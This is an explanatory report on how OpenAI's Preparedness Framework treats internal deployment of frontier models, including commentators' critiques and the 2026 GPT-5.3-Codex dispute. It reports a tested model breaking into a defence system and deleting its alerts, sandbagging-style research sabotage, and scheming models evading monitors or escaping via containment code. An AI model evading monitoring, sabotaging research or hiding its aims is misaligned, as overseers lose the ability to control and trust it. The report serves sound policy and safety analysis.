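# Whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs the internal deployment of its frontier models

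## What the 2023 and 2025 frameworks require for internal use and for public release

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It lists the capabilities that OpenAI tests for, sets levels of danger, and states which protections a model needs at each level. OpenAI issued the first version, a beta, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Many of the requirements in both versions depend on whether OpenAI "deploys" a model, a term that is harder to apply when only OpenAI's staff can use the model than when it is on sale.

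Internal deployment means a company's use of a model it built, for example as a coding or research agent, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser.) External deployment, or public release, means making the model available to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate headings for the two.

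OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists internal deployments of frontier models (the most capable of their time) among the company's highest-risk workloads, because these deployments can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

The models a company uses internally may also be stronger than the ones it sells. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' debates. Part of the gap is publicly visible, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mills, people at both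 companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. If either company did keep its best models internal, a safety policy that depended on public release would rarely apply to them.

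This worry predates the Axios report. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, named the Preparedness Framework among the policies that focus on testing models before public release. The beta version of the framework was still in force at the time.

### The beta of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research without people. Each risk could be "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". OpenAI's Preparedness team was to score a model twice. For the pre-mitigation score, the team would test the model without protections, including copies it had trained further for the misuse in question, to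 find the worst the model could do. For the post-mitigation score, the team would repeat the tests with the protections in place.

OpenAI's "safety baselines" allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's post-mitigation score was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. Once a model reached "high" before mitigation, OpenAI also had to strengthen its security against theft of the model, which might mean limiting access to a short list of named people.

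In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", and development as the activities that enhance the technology. An engineer at OpenAI who has an unreleased model write code is not releasing anything, so the "medium" limit on deployment did not apply. The "high" limit on development did not clearly apply either, since using a finished model is not the same as enhancing it. A model that scored "high" in cybersecurity even after mitigation could carry out an attack from start to finish once someone gave it a detailed strategy. OpenAI could not have released such a model, but its staff could have gone on using it every day, subject only to the security rule.

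OpenAI did not use "deploying" entirely consistently. It listed "deploying only into restricted environments" among the measures that tighter security "might require", and explained this as running the model only in such environments. Here "deploying" seems to include use on the company's own machines. But the item is an example of a possible security measure, and it sets no condition on who may use the model or for what.

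OpenAI did consider dangers inside the company. The beta's sample scorecard, which contains placeholder results, includes one test of whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new location, and another of whether it could break through the defences around those weights. Success on these tests would have raised a model's score, which governed its release and further development.

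The beta applied most firmly to unreleased models through its testing requirements. OpenAI committed to running evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. In one of the beta's example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and forecasts that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has mitigations that would keep the score at "high" or below. The rule applies even though no release is planned, but it restricts only training, not use.

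The beta has only one sentence setting requirements for the danger that a model might act against its makers' wishes. OpenAI wrote that to protect against "critical" pre-mitigation risk, it needed "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start tasks at that level of risk unless explicitly instructed. The beta did not require such evidence for "high" risk.

### Which systems version 2 covers

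OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), or version 2, drops the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI had not used operationally in its preparedness work, and keeps two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The thresholds apply in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

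OpenAI also gave up the post-mitigation score, calling it a flawed approach to run the capability tests again on the protected model. Under version 2 it writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The protections are of several kinds:

- Misuse safeguards stop a malicious user from causing severe harm with the model. Examples are training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, and restricting access to people whom OpenAI trusts.
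- Misalignment safeguards stop the model from causing severe harm by its own unauthorised actions. A second AI system might watch an agent's actions, or the agent might work in a sealed environment with few permissions.
- Security controls protect the model and its systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

Section 3.2 applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. One of OpenAI's examples is any agentic system, "including significant agents deployed only internally", that substantially advances the capability frontier. Deployment in version 2 can therefore take place wholly inside the company, which departs from the beta's footnote.

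Coverage is still broader for external deployment than for internal use. OpenAI lists "every frontier model" that it plans to deploy externally, but its example for internal use is limited to significant agents that represent a substantial increase in capability. An internal model only slightly better than its predecessor would probably not be covered unless its gain in capability were unexpectedly large. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders, decides ambiguous cases.

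Version 2 is looser than the beta on when testing must happen. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI states in general terms that it also tests during development. But version 2 drops the beta's requirement to test when effective compute doubles. Instead, OpenAI will apply the framework to a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in mid-training) if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk before external deployment.

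### Four imagined models

A table in section 2.2 of version 2 lists the duties for each category. The table below applies them to four hypothetical models, each of which has reached only one threshold.

| Imagined model | Before internal use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology | Security controls at the High standard | The same security controls, and misuse safeguards at the High standard |
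| High in cybersecurity | Security controls at the High standard; for "large-scale" internal deployment, also misalignment safeguards at the High standard | The same security controls, and misuse safeguards at the High standard |
| High in self-improvement | Security controls at the High standard | The same security controls; no further safeguard listed |
| Critical in any category | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls at a Critical standard | The same halt; no separate rule for release |

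The biology model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, but OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for it only "before external deployment". The danger OpenAI names is a rise in attacks by non-state groups, which are outside the company. The framework also accepts "trust-based access" as a ground for judging a deployment safe. This is the claim that the people with access will not misuse the model, and a company can make it more easily about its staff than about the public. An employee could still be malicious, and the only requirement for internal use that addresses this risk is the security controls, which OpenAI designs against internal as well as external adversaries.

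A model with High cybersecurity capability can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI's concern is partly that such a model, if it could also act alone over long periods, might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Cybersecurity is the only High entry in the table that lists misalignment safeguards, and it lists them "for large-scale internal deployment".

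OpenAI does not define "large-scale" anywhere. The term could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the number of copies that run at once, the computing power those copies use or the systems they can reach. A dozen researchers directing thousands of agents would be a small deployment by number of users but a very large one by any other count. It is also uncertain which models the duty covers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, qualified its summary of the rule with the word "probably", and in 2026 the rule became the subject of a public dispute.

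The self-improvement entry is the oddest of the four because its High threshold describes large-scale internal deployment, yet its only safeguard is security controls, which deal mainly with theft and intrusion. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024. OpenAI explains the threshold as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need for self-improvement at the Critical level, but the table requires only the security part.

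Another table in version 2, on Research Categories, narrows the gap somewhat. These are capabilities that OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. Under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long and harmful series of actions without human direction, OpenAI lists as a "potential response" a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model at High or Critical in any Tracked Category. The biology and self-improvement models would therefore need a report too, whether or not they were released publicly. This is weaker than a duty to have safeguards that meet a given standard, and OpenAI deferred setting internal and external safeguard milestones until the category matures.

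The duties at High can arguably be read more strictly than the four rows suggest. In section 4.2, OpenAI promises that covered systems at High will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and section 3.2 counts some internal agents as covered deployments. Together, these sections would hold such an agent to the general test in all three categories. However, the words "before external deployment" in the biology entry would add little if misuse safeguards were already required before internal use. The two readings may lead to similar results in practice, because SAG judges the risk of each particular deployment. It could find that a biology model needs no refusals while only vetted staff can use it. Much then depends on the meaning of "sufficiently minimize", which critics find vague.

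### Critical models

At the Critical level, the requirements for internal use and public release are nearly the same, because OpenAI requires safeguards during development, regardless of whether or when it releases the model. The framework does not yet set the standard those safeguards must meet, and its appendix on safeguards describes only what High requires. For all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and controls.

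Section 4.4 is headed "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but its text discusses development and does not mention internal use again. Read literally, the text would allow a company to stop training a Critical model but keep using the finished version internally, since further development would have halted. That would be a strained reading of a policy that calls for such models to be "treated with extreme caution", and it fails in the self-improvement category, where a model used in OpenAI's research is helping to develop its successors.

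That category also has a timing problem. One of the two signs of Critical self-improvement is a generational advance in models, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could observe it, the model would have been in internal use for months. The other sign, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is meant to give earlier warning.

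In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical.

### Disclosure and decisions

Outsiders can check little of this for a model used only internally. In section 5.2, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying for "major deployments", along with information on safeguards for models beyond High. It does not define "major", so an agent used across the whole company might qualify, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the practice as publishing findings "with each frontier model release". Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information,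 and can report suspected violations. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a deployment warrants it, whereas the beta promised independent audits of the scorecard evaluations.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, for that purpose. The Frontier Governance Framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

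Version 2 uses the same decision procedure, described in Appendix B, for internal and external deployments. SAG reviews the reports on each covered deployment and can recommend going ahead, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints SAG's members and chair and may decide without SAG's participation, so SAG cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

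Under the beta, the Preparedness team also sent a monthly report on risk levels to SAG, the leadership and the board, whether or not a release was coming. Version 2 does not provide for this report. The board's knowledge of a model in internal use therefore depends more on whether OpenAI treats that use as a covered deployment and on what the committee asks.

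## How OpenAI, outside commentators and former staff read the framework

Commentators largely agree on what version 2 calls for before OpenAI releases a model. They disagree about whether its rules give enough protection when only OpenAI's staff use the model, and whether those rules bind the company at all.

### The case for OpenAI's design

In version 2 and its announcement, OpenAI does not explain why it asks for fewer safeguards before internal use than before release. It does describe a method that could justify the difference. For each deployment, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur, then chooses safeguards against each.

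The best argument for the design, which goes further than those documents, is that misuse is mainly a worry at release, because OpenAI's employees are few compared with the public and the company can vet them and log their access. Some employees also need a model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because version 2 of the framework calls for capability tests on a model that hardly ever refuses. Requiring every internal copy to refuse would make it harder to find out what the model can do.

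The remaining risks are theft of the model and harmful actions by the model itself. Security controls at the High standard address theft. The High cybersecurity rule addresses misalignment, on the assumption that a model must be good at hacking to get past the sandboxes and monitors around it. At the Critical level, OpenAI wants protection against both misalignment and "malicious actors (either internal or external)", whether or not it plans to release the model. On this view, internal protection increases with the danger, and a broader rule would slow research for little benefit.

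One critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, supports part of this argument. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his review of the beta, he worried less about employees' access to models with dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities than about other risks.

The assumption about hacking is weaker. A model inside an AI company may not need to hack anything, because staff may already have given it access. AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that a model might escape by exploiting its role in writing the code meant to contain it. The table in version 2 would allow a model rated High only in biology or self-improvement to do such work without misalignment safeguards.

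Adler published a post on his blog, *Clear-Eyed AI*, on 4 April 2025, eleven days before version 2. He asked AI companies in general, as a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming (a model hiding its aims from its overseers) and follow up on anything worrying. He thought they would probably soon also need systems that could intervene in real time. Version 2 includes much of what he wanted, but only as examples. An appendix lists safeguards that OpenAI might use, including logging agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit and reviewing those actions afterwards.

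### A real but weak advance

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, considered version 2 much better than the beta on misalignment because it prominently includes risks from misaligned models during internal deployment. He also approved of its coverage of agents that OpenAI uses only internally. He objected mainly to the evidence OpenAI would accept as proof of safety.

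Under version 2, OpenAI can show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough by establishing one or more of five claims for each known route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It consistently applies human values, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Human and AI overseers detect and stop harmful actions.
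- The system around the model denies it the access it would need.

Stein-Perlman was most concerned about the claims on values and instructions. OpenAI's suggested evidence for them includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and the record of earlier models. A scheming model could pass such tests by taking catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred until it was in use. He thought the claims about oversight and access could be good, but expected deep flaws in OpenAI's methods for testing them.

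The appendix does suggest at least one tougher test of OpenAI's oversight, in which red-teamers train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or play the part of one, and see whether the monitors catch it. This test does not depend on the real model behaving honestly. But the appendix's examples are optional, so OpenAI could use the tougher test for one internal agent and rely on past good behaviour for another.

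In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for setting out its plans clearly but judged the new version, on balance, a step backwards. He also pointed out an inconsistency directly relevant to internal use. OpenAI acknowledges that misaligned models pose risks in several of its Tracked Categories, yet it requires misalignment safeguards in only one.

The gap matters most for self-improvement. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's rules would let it offer a model rated High in this category to the world with only security controls. He added that a company with anything close to a superhuman AI researcher would keep it from competitors for ordinary business reasons. If he is right, OpenAI has the strongest commercial reason to keep a model internal in a category where the table lists no misalignment safeguards at High. Stein-Perlman, too, tentatively wished that internal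 deployment of such a model would trigger those safeguards.

Mowshowitz also objected to how OpenAI plans to respond if it finds that a model tends to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers. For a model at High or Critical, OpenAI would make sure that the case for the safeguards holds up despite that tendency. It could therefore keep using the model internally if it judged the remaining protections strong enough. Mowshowitz accepted containing an untrustworthy model as an extra layer of defence, or for narrow use when there was no better option, but called it "madness" as the main plan.

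### Whether the text guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) went further than either reviewer. It applied affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible for different people, to version 2 of the framework. The paper classified passages by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow actions by OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under this scheme, people can work around everything except a demand or a refusal. The paper also compared the risks OpenAI tracks with the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature.

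According to one paper, Version 2 requests evaluation of a small minority of risks but does not demand evaluation of any. The paper also finds that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the CEO to deploy more dangerous ones, especially if other developers do so. The only action the paper's tables list as refused is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) blocking a decision by OpenAI's leadership.

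Coggins and colleagues argue that nothing in version 2 is a demand, partly because the framework is materially just a PDF file. The same is true of every written company policy, so this does not show that OpenAI's is unusually weak. The finding about "medium" capabilities is also less striking than it sounds, since any policy with thresholds permits what falls below them, and the beta already let OpenAI release "medium" models. The finding about the CEO is stronger because it rests on OpenAI's explicit wording. Although the paper did not examine internal deployment separately, this finding applies there too, since the same people decide on internal use and on release.

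Little of the criticism from former staff concerns the framework's rules for internal use. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Adler wrote of version 2 that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that it wasn't strictly required to.

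His complaint also applies to internal use, though he did not say so in those remarks. OpenAI says testers should match their methods to the access they expect users to have, for example by fine-tuning models whose weights it will release. Some of its staff can fine-tune models that the public never receives. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should test fine-tuned versions before giving those staff access, but version 2 of the framework does not require this.

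David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 criticising the company's culture and its pace of launches. He argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as its systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In The News International's summary of his view, the problem was not a missing rule (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). If so, clearer wording about internal deployment would achieve little by itself. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

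Two other former employees made criticisms less closely related to the framework. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy lead, had accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to AI safety. He was criticising a different document, and version 2 of the framework did not yet exist. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly, but he did not mention the framework in that remark.

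### How the shared objections fare against the text

The reviewers' complaint about vagueness centres on OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Stein-Perlman argued that this is almost meaningless, since reducing risk sufficiently would be the right standard for any dangerous model. In its announcement, OpenAI claimed to have introduced stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. This claim has some basis, because OpenAI undertakes to find a way to measure how well each safeguard works and to set a level it must reach, and the Safeguards Report must assess the remaining risk. But OpenAI sets those levels itself for each deployment, and version 2 gives no maximum for the remaining risk. A reader with access to the report can therefore check whether OpenAI followed the procedure, but cannot tell in advance which internal deployments the standard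 would rule out.

The objection to the CEO's final say is largely correct. Mowshowitz had wanted the Preparedness team, SAG, the leadership and the board each to be able to veto risky deployments and further development. He concluded that under version 2 ["It's Sam Altman's call"], because he doubted the board would use its power to reverse a decision. Stein-Perlman likewise expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted.

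Coggins and colleagues add that Altman, the CEO, co-leads the board's safety committee, but they rely on OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, so they don't establish who sat on it once version 2 was in force. The leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from SAG. In OpenAI's defence, someone has to, and Mowshowitz preferred the company's openness about this to a promise it did not intend to keep.

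The marginal-risk clause drew the sharpest public criticism. It lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in a category if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz were milder, because OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Stein-Perlman thought the section was good but did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective. Mowshowitz wanted a trusted third party to check that it had done so.

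For internal use, the clause should matter less than its critics fear. If criminals can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, OpenAI's restrictions on its own product prevent less harm. But a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to disable the company's monitoring, so weaker misalignment safeguards would usually fail the condition on overall risk. However, SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and that step is less strict because OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to it.

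The objection holds for disclosure. OpenAI has no clear duty to publish anything about a model it uses only internally, except that it would have to acknowledge invoking the marginal-risk clause. Even public release does not guarantee a report. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. Stein-Perlman also noticed that the promised disclosures cover the Tracked Categories but not long-range autonomy, which may be the capability that determines whether a model needs misalignment safeguards. OpenAI might reasonably want to keep an unreleased model's abilities from competitors, but version 2 already allows it to redact or summarise what it publishes.

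Staff may not be much better informed. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former employee who said information about safety procedures was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Staff's right to ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation helps only if they know that a deployment has gone to SAG.

### What High and Critical require inside the company

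Defenders and critics of OpenAI's design disagree first about which models need misalignment safeguards at the High capability level. A defender can accept requiring them for cybersecurity alone, because that is where a model gains the skills to defeat its containment. Adler's concern about trusted access and Mowshowitz's about self-improvement suggest that any powerful agent doing important work inside the company needs safeguards. Even the scope of the cybersecurity requirement is uncertain. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman suspected that it might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. This ambiguity became important in 2026, when the advocacy groups the Midas Project and Encode complained about OpenAI's conduct.

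Readings of the framework differ on when OpenAI must stop development over Critical capabilities and whether any safeguards would be enough. Mowshowitz wanted development to halt before a model reached the threshold. In his review of the beta version, he was uncomfortable with OpenAI even training a model that was Critical in cybersecurity, "or letting it hang out internally". He also calculated that if OpenAI relied on the slower of its two signs of Critical self-improvement, models would advance at least three generations before it noticed.

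OpenAI partly answers the point about timing by extending the additional safeguards to models it forecasts will reach Critical. Mowshowitz doubted this would be enough, because he knew of no plausibly adequate safeguards at that level. A defender could reply that OpenAI cannot write detailed rules for capabilities nobody has yet seen, and that the halt protects everyone in the meantime. That reply is more convincing if the rules are ready when the first such model arrives. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was nearing the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

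## The High cybersecurity rule in dispute: GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face breach

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long coding tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and so the first test of the rule requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the High rating as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High but could not rule it out. OpenAI measures this capability with professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on emulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.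 OpenAI considers reaching these thresholds necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the emulated networks have no defenders who might interrupt an attack.

Most of OpenAI's safeguards at the time, such as refusal training, automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks, were against misuse by customers. OpenAI had also been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

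### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group argued that the High rating had triggered misalignment safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

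In a note in the system card, OpenAI had written that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needs these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this explicit in a later version. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including SAG, had confirmed this.

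Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

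OpenAI may not have invented its reading to get out of trouble, since Stein-Perlman had suspected the same limit ten months earlier.

### How the two readings fit version 2

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column of version 2's Tracked Categories table, where OpenAI uses it in describing the risk that a model might get past its sandboxes and monitoring. The misalignment entry in the neighbouring safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

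OpenAI reads the columns together. On this reading, each safeguard addresses the risk listed beside it, so OpenAI does not need the safeguard where that risk cannot arise. OpenAI's general procedure of matching safeguards to plausible harms gives this reading some support.

Other parts of version 2 count against it. When OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it wrote the limit into the safeguard's own entry, as it did with misuse safeguards "for external deployment". It could have added an autonomy condition in the same way.

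The appendix on safeguards is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of five claims that OpenAI can establish, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as suggested evidence. A model's inability to act alone is therefore one way to satisfy the rule, and OpenAI has to argue for it in a report that SAG reviews. If the rule never applied to models that can't act alone, the claim would have little use at the High level, because cybersecurity is the only category there that calls for misalignment safeguards.

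The Research Categories table also supports the Midas Project's reading, because its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report at High or Critical in any category. OpenAI could answer that the whole row presupposes autonomy, and that the column heading promises only a "potential response". But the row's only stated condition is the capability level. OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy, since a nearby row, on models that undermine their safeguards, refers to "the discovered capability and/or propensity". Taken literally, the autonomy row applied well before February 2026, because OpenAI was already treating other GPT-5 models as High in biology.

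The Midas Project's reading of when the duty arises is therefore better. OpenAI's reading may well be what its drafters intended, but it requires applying the condition from another column and overlooking the appendix.

The readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Even under the stricter one, OpenAI could have defended its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the model could not act alone for long. It would have had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report and support it with evaluations.

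### The evidence that the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published ten months earlier, had listed long-range autonomy evaluations as evidence.

The results in the card were mixed. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which measures how well a model plans and carries out multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of the challenges. However, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making meaningful progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI thought the model's results on the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

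In one scenario, a defence system detected the model's attack and stopped it from finishing. The model then found an unintended way into that system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had told the model to attack in this simulation, so the result isn't evidence of what the model would do unprompted. But it shows some ability to get around monitoring, which is the danger OpenAI describes in the risk column.

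Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research tasks than any model it had evaluated before. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's defence is largely such an argument. However, the tasks were short, and Apollo had instructed the model to sabotage them. Apollo did not test whether the model could hide the sabotage from realistic monitoring.

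OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as not autonomous because it lacked evidence of autonomy. Version 2 sets no threshold for autonomy, so OpenAI was not formally required to apply the same caution. But by OpenAI's own reading, whether a mandatory safeguard applies depends on the model's autonomy, so if OpenAI cannot measure autonomy reliably, it may not know when the safeguard is required.

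The question became more pressing with later models. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of the eleven CyScenarioBench challenges, which Irregular interpreted as a sign of greater capability in long scenarios. The cyber safeguards OpenAI described for that model, such as blocking messages and reviewing accounts, were again aimed at misuse.

OpenAI addressed internal deployment again in the GPT-5.5 system card. It wrote that it had no evidence that the model had either the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy needed to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It based this on proxy tests and on limits observed during internal use, where the model had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal. OpenAI had also extended its misalignment tests to internal coding traffic. GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than earlier models in most categories, but OpenAI found no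 severe cases. This evidence was better than benchmarks alone because it came from internal use. OpenAI was still arguing that the model did not need the safeguards, and in that passage it did not describe any that met the High standard.

With GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, OpenAI treated every member as High in cybersecurity, including the cheapest.

### What SB 53 made binding

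SB 53 gives legal force to a company's own policy. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a large developer that does not comply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Large developers must separately send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

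The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. Gallagher compared the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion.

Whether OpenAI broke SB 53 in February depends partly on which document was its framework under the law. The most likely candidate is the Preparedness Framework. Nolan described its commitments as legally binding in February. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed the Midas Project's reading of them and expressed confidence that the company was complying with SB 53, but did not argue that the Preparedness Framework lay outside the law. The Frontier Governance Framework cannot have been the document in its published form,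 because OpenAI (2026) announced it only on 28 May. However, neither the spokesperson's reply nor the May announcement names the document OpenAI was relying on at the time.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws. It would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Since May the legal position has been less favourable to critics. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only to a limited extent, but it does cover the type of risk at issue in the February dispute, a model getting around oversight, so it may well be relevant to an agent like GPT-5.3-Codex. However, its middle tier for cyber risk repeats the definition of High almost word for word while omitting the requirement for misalignment safeguards in large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations and allows itself to approve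 a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A group that wanted to repeat the Midas Project's complaint would have to show a breach of these looser terms.

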